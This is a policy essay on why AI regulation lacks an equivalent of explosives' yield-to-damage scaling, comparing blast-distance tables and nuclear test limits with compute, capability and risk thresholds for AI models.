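# Why AI regulation has no yield-to-damage function, and the attempts to build one

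## What a yield-to-damage function is and what a regulator can do with one

A yield-to-damage function is a rule that turns one quantity, measured in advance, into an expected amount of damage with a known margin of error. The name comes from explosives. A bomb's yield is the energy it releases, usually given as the weight of TNT that would release as much (a kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT). Engineers can use the yield to calculate how far from the explosion walls will collapse. A law that limits the amount of explosive in a shed therefore also limits the damage an explosion there could do to the house next door, and lawmakers know roughly how much damage they have allowed.

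Governments have also begun to regulate artificial intelligence with numerical thresholds, above which a developer must report, test or hold back a model. The most common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the US. Other rules refer to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method for comparing models.

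Defenders of these thresholds make fairly modest claims for them. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call compute the most suitable metric currently available for picking out models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise treats a compute threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. A correlation good enough for a filter doesn't give a regulator an estimate of damage, as a bomb's blast radius does, and nobody has shown that operations, test scores or any other number in the AI rules predicts how much harm a system will do. The size of the gap between AI metrics and yield also depends on how much yield itself predicts, which is less than its reputation suggests.

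### How blast scales

A detonation compresses the surrounding air into a shock front that moves rapidly outward. Damage to a building depends mostly on the peak overpressure, which is how far the pressure in that front rises above normal air pressure, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). The pressure drops as the front expands because the same energy is spread through a volume of air that grows with the cube of the distance. A charge with eight times the energy therefore produces a given peak overpressure at twice the distance, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.

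Engineers write this as a scaled distance:

Z = R / W^(1/3)

Here R is the distance from the explosion, W is the yield, and Z is the scaled distance. Two explosions produce the same peak overpressure at points with the same Z. Researchers can therefore measure pressure against Z using small charges, then use the curve to predict the pressure from larger charges that would be impractical to test.

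*The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the US government handbook that Samuel Glasstone and Philip Dolan compiled, uses a one-kiloton burst as its reference. An overpressure that reaches a distance d₁ from a one-kiloton burst reaches d₁ × W^(1/3) from a W-kiloton burst, provided that the burst height is also multiplied by W^(1/3). A thousandfold rise in yield therefore increases the radius tenfold and the area within it a hundredfold. The United States has built weapons whose yields differ by about that much. The Hiroshima bomb yielded roughly 15 kilotons, and Castle Bravo, the largest American test, yielded 15,000 according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017).

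Multiplying the yield by a thousand multiplies the area by only a hundred. A thousand one-kiloton bombs, spaced so that their circles do not overlap, would therefore cover ten times as much ground as a single thousand-kiloton bomb. A regulator needs the formula to see that a cap on total kilotons is the wrong limit if it ignores how many warheads share them.

The Department of Defense's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), which covers American military explosives, links pressure to damage. It uses the same relation, rearranged as D = K × W^(1/3), where D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds and K is the scaled distance. Each value of K comes with an expected pressure and a description of the effects at that distance. Some of the values for 8,000 pounds, whose cube root is 20, are as follows.

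| K | Distance for 8,000 lb | Peak overpressure | Expected damage to ordinary buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 180 ft | 12 psi | Severe, approaching total destruction |
| 18 | 360 ft | 3.5 psi | About 50% of replacement cost, or more |
| 24 | 480 ft | 2.3 psi | About 20% of replacement cost |
| 40 | 800 ft | 1.2 psi | About 5% of replacement cost |

The regulation describes K as dependent on "the risk assumed or permitted". K is therefore a policy choice, while the cube root is set by physics. This separation is valuable to a regulator because officials can disagree about whether a family home should get K24 or K40 while agreeing on how much damage its roof would suffer at each.

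### From the formula to the law

Civilian storage of explosives in the United States follows the *Table of distances for storage of explosive materials*, issued by ATF, the federal explosives regulator. The table requires 400 feet between 1,000 pounds of explosive and the nearest inhabited building if an earth mound or similar barricade stands between them, and 800 feet if nothing does. For 8,000 pounds the distances are 800 and 1,600 feet, so eight times the explosive requires twice the distance, as cube-root scaling predicts. The table follows the cube root less closely at larger weights. At 300,000 pounds the barricaded distance is 2,275 feet, whereas a strict K40 rule would give about 2,680.

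The table's makers worked from records of past explosions, not from the formula. *The American Table of Distances* (2026), published by the Institute of Makers of Explosives (IME), the manufacturers' association, recounts how a committee of powder manufacturers began work in 1909, when most explosives travelled by rail and the storage sheds stood near the tracks. The committee judged foreign rules unsuitable for American conditions, so it collected records of explosions spanning almost fifty years and involving anything from very small amounts to nearly a million pounds. For each explosion, it asked how far substantial structural damage had reached, not counting broken windows and fallen plaster. The committee published its distances in December 1910, and reviews in 1919 and 1939 found no reason for significant changes.

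So a damage function can be derived from accident records without much theory. It requires a long series of accidents for which someone recorded both the quantity and the damage.

Once the table exists, officials can read it in either direction. Given the explosive, they find the distance; given a house 400 feet away and a barricade, they find that the shed may hold 1,000 pounds. An inspector can check compliance with a scale and a tape measure. Nobody has to predict who might set the explosive off, or why, because the table assumes that it goes off. IME credits it with a century in which no detonation in a storage magazine caused a death or serious injury at the distances prescribed. (That is the industry's own account, and such detonations are rare.)

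The table is also limited by its assumption that the shed explodes. It does not account for how likely an explosion is or how many people live at the far end of the distance. IME therefore advises against storing large quantities in built-up areas, where many buildings would stand at the minimum distance. Although the one-number rule had worked for a century, IME has also offered risk-assessment software since 2007 that accounts for the probability of an explosion and estimates its consequences in detail. It recommends the software when unusually many or few people are nearby.

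Arms control has also used yield to limit weapons development. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which forbids underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons. That is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which by the cube root means a little over twice its blast radius. The Ford White House explained in 1976, in *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, that the limit would reduce the explosive force of new warheads, since neither side would rely on a design it could not test at full power. The limit cannot have been about damage from the tests themselves, because an underground test flattens no city. The treaty regulates a development activity in order to limit what the finished product can do, and in that respect it is the closest nuclear equivalent to a rule about training runs.

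The treaty also shows how much work it takes to apply a numerical limit, even to a physical quantity. Each side had to infer the other's yields from seismic waves, and the same explosion produces a different signal in wet rock than in dry. The 1974 protocol therefore required the two governments to exchange the density, water saturation and other properties of the rock at their test sites, along with the true yields of two past explosions from each testing area, so that seismologists could calibrate their instruments. Even the designers could not predict a yield exactly. *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history by the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. The treaty came into force only in December 1990, after the two sides had agreed on a new protocol with on-site inspection for tests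 planned above 35 kilotons and direct measurement of the shock wave for those above 50.

### What yield leaves out

The Nagasaki bomb, at about 21 kilotons, was some 40 percent more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. Cube-root scaling gives it a blast radius about 12 percent larger and an area about 25 percent larger. Yet it killed between half and three-fifths as many people, depending on the estimate. Wellerstein (2020), in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?*, finds that published estimates cluster around two pairs of figures: 70,000 dead at Hiroshima and 40,000 at Nagasaki in the American counts of the 1940s, or 140,000 and 70,000 in a recount by Japanese and international scientists in the 1970s. Terrain explains part of the difference. Hiroshima lies on a flat delta, while mountain ridges enclosed the valley where the second bomb fell and shielded the rest of Nagasaki, according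 to UCLA's *Children of the Atomic Bomb*.

Risk specialists have terms for these differences. Yield measures only the hazard, which is the source of possible harm, here the explosion. Exposure is the people and buildings the hazard can reach, such as those in the open delta or on the near side of the ridge. Vulnerability is how badly the hazard harms what it reaches. Risk combines all three with probability, and means how likely harm is and how large it would be.

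Windows facing the same explosion at the same distance can differ widely in vulnerability, depending on their size. At K100, where the overpressure is only 0.3 psi, the Department of Defense gives a window of two square feet a 6 percent chance of breaking. The chance is 55 percent for a window of four square feet and 100 percent for one of ten and a half square feet.

Exposure is harder to determine, which is the main reason estimates of the death toll still differ by a factor of about two. American investigators in the 1940s built something close to a yield-to-deaths function, a curve of mortality against distance from the explosion. School records were especially useful, showing that around 98 percent of schoolchildren died at about one kilometre from the centre of Hiroshima. But to turn the curve into a total, the investigators needed to know how many people were in the city that day,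 and Wellerstein explains that the official figures missed many, including Korean forced labourers and commuters. Stafford Warren, who led one of the American surveys, told Congress that he had no figures he could call "more than a guess", even though he was estimating after the event, with a fixed yield and a city he could inspect.

A worse problem arises when the calculation omits a kind of damage entirely. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* (2004) documents how American war planners, for more than half a century, predicted nuclear damage from blast alone and left out fire, even though fire had devastated Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She argues that mass fire from modern weapons often, and predictably, does more damage than blast. By her analysis, the weapons could be two to five times as lethal as the targeting models predicted. As a result, the United States built more warheads, and more powerful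 ones, than its own war plans required.

Physics gives some reason to expect fire to cause a larger share of the damage as yield increases. Radiant heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, which grows with the square of the distance, while blast fills the volume, which grows with the cube. When yield rises twentyfold, from 15 kilotons to 300, the radius for a given overpressure grows about 2.7 times. The radius for a given dose of heat would grow about 4.5 times if the air absorbed none of it, though real air absorbs some. A function that covers only blast, even if it is accurate at every yield, will therefore miss a growing share of the total damage as yield increases.

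Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who had studied American targeting methods, accused Eden of assuming a conspiracy and said planners had not deliberately left fire out. In a follow-up, *Book Review on Fire* (2005), he added that her comparison of a 300-kiloton weapon with the Hiroshima bomb was unfair, because she had put the larger burst at 1,500 feet when cube-root scaling called for about 5,000. Brode, also in *Book Review on Fire*, defended Eden's book as carefully researched and called its account of how the government handled fire the most complete he knew, though he admitted that it drew heavily on his own work. The omission matters more here than the motive, because planners kept using a precise, well-tested function for one effect of the weapon as the measure of all its damage.

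### The nuclear comparison in AI policy

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons are usually thinking about institutions. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and UN Secretary-General António Guterres have all cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guiding example for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, agree that both technologies can cause catastrophes and that both depend on scarce physical inputs, enriched uranium or plutonium for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. But they point out that a finished model is easy to copy, and that no line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI, since a system that helps chemists find drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) goes further, arguing that chips aren't scarce enough to serve the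 same role as uranium. It adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI increases gradually.

These arguments are mostly about who can get the technology, and they could all be correct without settling whether AI has a usable unit of damage. Dynamite is also dual-use, and quarries buy it by the ton, but the distance tables still work because a given charge does the same damage to a house no matter who owns the explosive. AI's generality is the difficulty that does apply to measuring damage. An explosive does its damage through blast, fragments, heat and, for a nuclear weapon, radiation. American planners left an important item out of even that short list, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose AI system.

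### Five tests for a candidate quantity

Yield determines the size of a hazard closely enough that someone else can factor in exposure and vulnerability. It does not forecast deaths, so it would be unfair to expect a number used in AI regulation to do so. The following tests check whether a quantity can determine the size of a hazard that closely. They are this report's own, and no statute or standards body has adopted them.

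1. Regulators can measure the quantity before the harm occurs.
2. More of it means more harm.
3. Researchers know the shape of the relation and the size of its error.
4. The relation holds across settings.
5. The quantity is hard to game.

Explosive yield can be estimated fairly accurately before an explosion. For a storage shed, this only requires weighing the explosives. A nuclear designer has to predict the yield, and the tolerance for slight breaches of the 150-kiloton limit shows that the prediction could be wrong, but not by enough to make the limit useless.

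A higher yield causes more harm if everything else is equal. A larger bomb dropped on the same city, from a suitably greater height, pushes every ring of damage outward. The rule can fail when the cities differ, as in August 1945, when the bomb dropped on Nagasaki had a higher yield than the one dropped on Hiroshima but killed fewer people. A regulator can still use the rule, provided that it includes the condition "other things equal" and officials remember that condition.

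Yield is strongest as a measure in the known shape and error of its relationship to damage, though both get worse as the calculation moves from air pressure to people. Cube-root scaling describes pressure very well. Damage to buildings can be estimated as a percentage of replacement cost, and the probability of a window breaking can be estimated down to a tenth of a percent. Scaling is less accurate for the human body. The Department of Defense puts an even chance of death from lung rupture at 76 feet from 8,000 pounds of explosive. Cube-root scaling would put that distance at 190 feet for 125,000 pounds, but the department's regulation gives 234 feet, almost a quarter farther, because the blast from a larger charge also lasts longer. For a whole city, the error is a factor of two or worse.

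The relation between yield and pressure holds across settings better than the relation between yield and deaths. The pressure curves in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* assume a standard atmosphere at sea level and nearly ideal ground, but with the handbook's separate adjustments for terrain and weather, the same curves apply in Nevada or Nagasaki. No similar adjustment can convert yield into deaths without a census. The main cause of death can also change with the size of the weapon. Zimmerman notes that a bomb of one or two kilotons kills mainly by radiation.

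Preventing gaming took more legal drafting than any other part of regulating by yield. The owner of a large stock of explosives could divide it among several small magazines and claim the short distance for each. American law blocks this by treating magazines that stand too close together as a single magazine holding the total. This is also sound physics, since blast waves from stacks that detonate within milliseconds of each other merge. The 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had a bigger loophole, because it exempted nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as engineering projects, and a device for digging a canal is not essentially different from a warhead. The two governments had to negotiate a second treaty that put the same 150-kiloton limit on each peaceful explosion. Firing several devices together posed another problem, because distant seismometers would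 register only their combined yield. American observers therefore gained the right to lower instruments into the hole beside each device in any Soviet group explosion above 150 kilotons in total.

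## The theoretical dispute over whether a model's properties can determine its harm

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that regulators won't find a counterpart to explosive yield in the AI model, the obvious place to look because a developer can measure it before anyone uses it. The model is the trained program, without the tools, interface and safeguards around it. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without first saying who will use it and in what circumstances. They also say that policymakers looking for a compute threshold had no meaningful basis for choosing one and converged on 10^26 operations "rather arbitrarily".

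### The same output in different hands

Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks somebody into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's current project, as emails from real colleagues do every day. The web page behind the link does the damage, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model. A developer could therefore stop a model from ever writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

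The harm also depends on what else the user has. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, and that a would-be bioterrorist's harder problems are obtaining materials, growing cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spreading the result. The same answer could therefore be useful only to someone who has a laboratory. The target's defenses also affect the harm. The best protection against a phishing email, whether a person or a model wrote it, is a scanner that catches it and a blocklist that stops the browser from opening the page it links to.

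Even a model that produced only true statements could be used to cause harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask such a model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context separately.

They allow exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included non-consensual intimate images, but removed them after a reader pointed out that the model cannot check for consent.

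Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, extends the argument to whole attacks. An attacker might use a model to scan social media profiles, pick targets, write the messages and exploit the stolen passwords. Each task has innocent uses, and the evidence of a crime lies in the attacker's own code, which links the tasks together. This part of the argument is weaker now that AI agents can link the tasks themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects test results in which Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. No model released before 2026 had completed it. A model that carries out all 32 steps has far more context than one that writes a single email, but the steps look much the same whether the user is a criminal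 or a security tester hired by the company.

Safety engineers outside AI would find most of this unremarkable. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather.

But much of the argument is about whether a model can tell good requests from bad ones, and estimating damage doesn't require that. To estimate how much fraud a model that writes better emails would add, a regulator needs to know the average effect across its users, not whether each email is fraudulent. The argument is still right that this average depends on the attackers, their resources and their victims' defences, none of which anyone can learn by examining the model.

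### Bounding harm instead of predicting it

O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Work on safety cases offers a more ambitious reply. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

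A sufficiently weak model is safe in anyone's hands, because a model that can't find flaws in software can't find them for a teenager or a spy agency. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this the inability argument. A developer making it claims that a system is too weak to cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it and removed every restriction. A red team (testers who play the attacker) works out how people or the AI itself might cause such an outcome, then designs easier "proxy tasks" that those strategies would require. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after further training aimed at them, the developer concludes that it would fail at the real thing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar case for a widely used system, with a list of capability red lines and evidence that the system crosses none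 of them.

A little notation shows why the two sides can both be right. Let H(m, c) be the harm that model m causes in context c, where the context includes the users, their other tools and the defenders. A predictor of expected harm estimates the average of H over the contexts that will actually occur. An upper bound is a number B(m) such that

H(m, c) ≤ B(m) for every realistic context c.

Narayanan and Kapoor's examples show that harm varies greatly with context, so a predictor based on the model alone will be inaccurate. The examples don't change the upper bound on harm, because it already assumes the worst context.

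An explosive charge's yield sets an upper bound on its blast, since the charge can't release more energy than it contains. Expected harm also depends on how likely an explosion is, so yield alone doesn't predict it. The American storage table uses yield as a bound by assuming that the whole stock explodes. This bound also predicts fairly well what an explosion would do, because a given charge has much the same effect every time. A model's worst use, by contrast, can be far more harmful than its typical use.

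The bound is also harder to establish for a model than for a shed of dynamite. Clymer and colleagues' argument holds only if the red team is about as good as real attackers at finding strategies and the model stays incapable while users modify it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, observes that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify and bound the ways their systems fail, but nobody can do this for general-purpose AI in open-ended surroundings. A model also has no single fixed level of capability to measure. In the simulated network attack, raising the model's allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. A model's failure at 100 million tokens therefore doesn't show that it would fail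 at a billion.

A bound of this kind is most useful for weak models. Once a model can carry out the attack, the inability argument no longer applies, and the regulator learns only that the harm could be large. The bound also concerns the worst single outcome, not the total harm. A model capable of nothing worse than petty fraud might pass every test for catastrophic capability and still cause large total losses if enough fraudsters used it.

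### Expected harm as a product of four factors

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break the expected harm from one type of attack over a year into four factors:

Expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

The number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the probability of success and the damage per success all depend partly on the model. A capable model lowers the skill an attack requires, so more people can try it, but their number also depends on how many want to and whether they can get access. Automation lets each attacker make more attempts, within the limits of their time and money. The model's ability most directly affects the probability of success, which also depends on the victim's defences. Damage per success depends mostly on what the victim has to lose,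 though a better model can help attackers reach richer or better-defended victims. In Murray and colleagues' estimates, AI raised harm through all four factors, and no single factor dominated.

The harm attributable to the model is the product with the model minus the product without it. Calculating the product separately for each kind of attacker and adding the results is also safer, because multiplying overall averages gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated, for example if the most skilled gangs also choose the richest victims.

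Suppose that a model can run ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and that none of these attacks would happen without the model. In one setting, anyone can use the model and the victims are small clinics with old software. In the other, the developer checks users' identities and the clinics have updated their software.

| Factor (invented values) | Open access, old software | Checked users, updated software |
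|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 0.2% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $100,000 |

If a model's expected harm is $100,000 in one setting and $10 million in another, any function of the model's properties alone must still give the same estimate for both, because its training compute and test scores haven't changed. The best compromise is $1 million, which is ten times too high for the first setting and ten times too low for the second.

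The inability argument is appealing because of the same arithmetic. If the model adds nothing to any of the four factors, it adds no harm, no matter how many criminals there are or how old the software is.

Even with a hundredfold gap between settings, a model could have something like a yield if its contribution to harm were separate from the setting's. Regulators could then measure the model once and multiply by a factor for the setting, much as the Department of Defense multiplies the cube root of the explosive's weight by K. Anterola and colleagues assume something like this. They estimate the harm from a model that the public can use through the developer's servers, then multiply by an exposure factor for other kinds of release. The factor is below 1 if the developer restricts access, but it can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because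 anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one kind of release but not another. They call the multiplier a simplifying assumption and its values illustrative.

The assumption can fail when the order of harm depends on the target. A model that excels at finding unknown software flaws adds little to an attack on a clinic that never fixed the known ones, since attackers could already get in, but it may add a lot to an attack on a bank that fixed them all. A model that excels at writing deceptive emails might do more harm than the first to the clinic and less to the bank. No single score can then rank the two models by harm in both settings, so the candidate fails both the test that more of the quantity means more harm and the test that the relation holds across settings.

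Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, take a position that accommodates both sides. They treat capabilities as sources of risk, but they use capability scores as inputs to a risk model instead of its output. Several groups have tried to estimate the other inputs, and whether anyone can do so well enough is an empirical question.

### Why the relation may shift over time

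Even a correct function could go out of date, partly because defenders use the same models. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of Google, which added language models to its fuzzers so that developers could find flaws before attackers did. Fuzzers are programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that regulators should track the balance between offence and defence in each domain, not offensive capability alone. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they add that fuzzers and similar tools have for years been far better than unaided humans at finding flaws. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders gained more from them because they had deeper access to their own systems.

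That essay also contains some of the best arguments against its own position. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process of adopting new tools that organisations go through. They recall that early internet malware completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they warn that AI might upset it again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. In 2024 they had judged that openly released models added little cybersecurity risk. Models improved a great deal in the two years between that judgement and this warning, while hospitals did not get worse at defending themselves. This suggests that a model's properties carry more information about harm than the title of the earlier essay implies.

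Society also adapts in ways that don't involve AI. Companies and governments responded to computer worms with better browsers, faster software updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, so a worm that would once have caused chaos now does less damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) proposes deliberate adaptation of this kind as a complement to restrictions on models. If such adaptation works, the same capability score will correspond to less harm in later years.

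Society's adaptation to AI may not work quickly enough, or at all. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it, so society's adjustment to AI may be increasing its exposure. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience underwhelming, and in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they call resilience the most neglected defence. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted their reply on government intervention, objects that AI poses emergent risks that even its developers don't know about. Society can't adapt in advance to a harm nobody has thought of, and a damage function would omit it too, just as the blast calculations omitted fire.

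Malicious users can also choose to use a model against the weakest targets, unlike a shock wave, which hits every wall at a given distance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 0.1 percent of the time at 990 hospitals and 20 percent of the time at another ten. The average success rate is about 0.3 percent. An attacker who can identify the ten will succeed at about 67 times that rate, until those hospitals improve their defences and the attacker moves on to other targets.

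This gives a regulator some reason to prefer bounds, since attackers who look for the worst case bring actual harm closer to it. But attackers can't always choose the worst case. Some can't tell which hospitals are weak, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can review an account's history and suspend it, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model.

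These shifts don't rule out a damage function, but it would have to be dated and regularly revised. The explosives makers' distance table changed little for decades. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that openly available models trail the most capable closed ones by only a few months, so a table for AI could be out of date within a year.

### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives different roles to thresholds based on training compute, capability and risk. Compute is the furthest from harm, because it is a rough proxy for capability, which is an imperfect proxy for risk. The closer a quantity is to harm, the harder it is to measure. A developer can forecast compute before training starts and test capabilities once the model exists, but estimates of risk are still highly unreliable.

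| Threshold | What it limits | Job that Koessler and colleagues assign |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Initial filter for closer scrutiny and precautions such as better security |
| Capability | What the model can do | Main trigger for further safety measures, including a pause |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Ideal basis for decisions, but too immature to rely on; for now, a guide to setting capability thresholds |

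Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These industries have long records of incidents and understand why their machines fail, while AI companies have few such records and little understanding of why their models fail.

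Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's premise, since they say risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. They also criticise companies for asking only whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely that harm is, which they argue can make thresholds too strict.

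Their procedure still needs a yield-to-damage function, because a company can't turn an acceptable level of risk into a capability threshold without knowing, at least roughly, how much risk each level of capability brings. Koessler and colleagues suggest estimating this from risk models, data on near misses and small-scale harm, and extrapolated trends. They warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to reach whatever estimate it wanted. One of their remedies is to divide the work. For a biological attack, separate assessors would estimate how much AI helps with the idea, the acquisition of materials, scale-up, formulation and release.

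## Training compute as a predictor of harm

To predict harm from training compute, a regulator would have to know how much better a model predicts text with more training operations, how much capability comes with better prediction, and how much damage comes with more capability. Researchers have carefully measured the link between operations and prediction. For the link between prediction and capability they have only rough figures that keep changing, and nobody has a comparable formula linking capability to damage.

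### From operations to prediction loss

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they run a vast amount of text through a model and adjust its parameters (another name for its weights) so that it gets better at guessing the next token. For a standard language model, the number of operations is approximately

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

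Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

which matches the figure that Meta published. The model is therefore above the EU's threshold and below the American one.

Pretraining lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Researchers take text that the model hasn't seen, note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted the results with

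L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training data become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and tokens, with α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28. If a developer divides its compute well between the two, the formula implies that the removable part of the loss, L − E, falls in proportion to C^−0.15. Ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of it. (Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, which make it about a third.)

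This resembles cube-root scaling for explosives, where researchers also fit a power law to small, cheap trials and use it to predict large, expensive ones. But unlike overpressure, which knocks down walls, loss is a measure of prediction error and does no damage itself. The formula could give the same loss for a model trained on software exploits as for one trained on recipes, if the two kinds of text were equally predictable.

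### The falling price of a capability

The constants in the formula are also specific to one way of building and training a model. When a developer keeps its methods fixed, compute is a good guide to capability. Meta trained the three Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens each, so they differ mainly in size. The research group Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters scores 115, the one with 70 billion 125, and the one with 405 billion 129.

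Compute is a much worse guide when methods differ. The table estimates training compute for five models from four developers using C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek-V3, N counts only the 37 billion parameters used for each token.

| Model | Released | Training compute | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 112 |
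| Llama 3 8B | April 2024 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 116 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 131 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |

DeepSeek-V3, released five months after Llama 3.1 405B, scored at least as well with less than a tenth of the compute. The margins of error overlap, so it may not be better. Under the EU's compute threshold, extra duties would have applied to Llama but not to DeepSeek.

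Microsoft's Phi-4 used about a forty-fifth of Llama's compute. Larger models wrote much of Phi-4's training text, so it is an example of distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Phi-4's total doesn't include the compute used to train those larger models. A recital in the EU's AI Act suggests counting the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic data, but generating text with a large model takes far less compute than training one.

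These models show the spread, not the average. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability costs C₀ operations today, then after t years it costs

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

At a sixfold decline per year, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold in about 15 months. The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from October 2023. On this trend, a developer in December 2026 could match a model trained with exactly that much compute in October 2023 using about 4 × 10^23 operations.

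That last figure extrapolates the trend further than is safe, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design that activates only part of the model for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. When gains vary with scale in this way, no single multiplier converts the operations of one year into those of another. A regulator who lowered a threshold in step with progress on the largest runs could lower it too far.

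Because efficiency keeps improving, a model's release date is a serious alternative to its compute as a predictor. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of forecasting AI agents' benchmark performance. Some started from compute and others from release date, and the team chose a method that starts from release date for frontier agents. Lawmakers could do little with a threshold based on release date, however.

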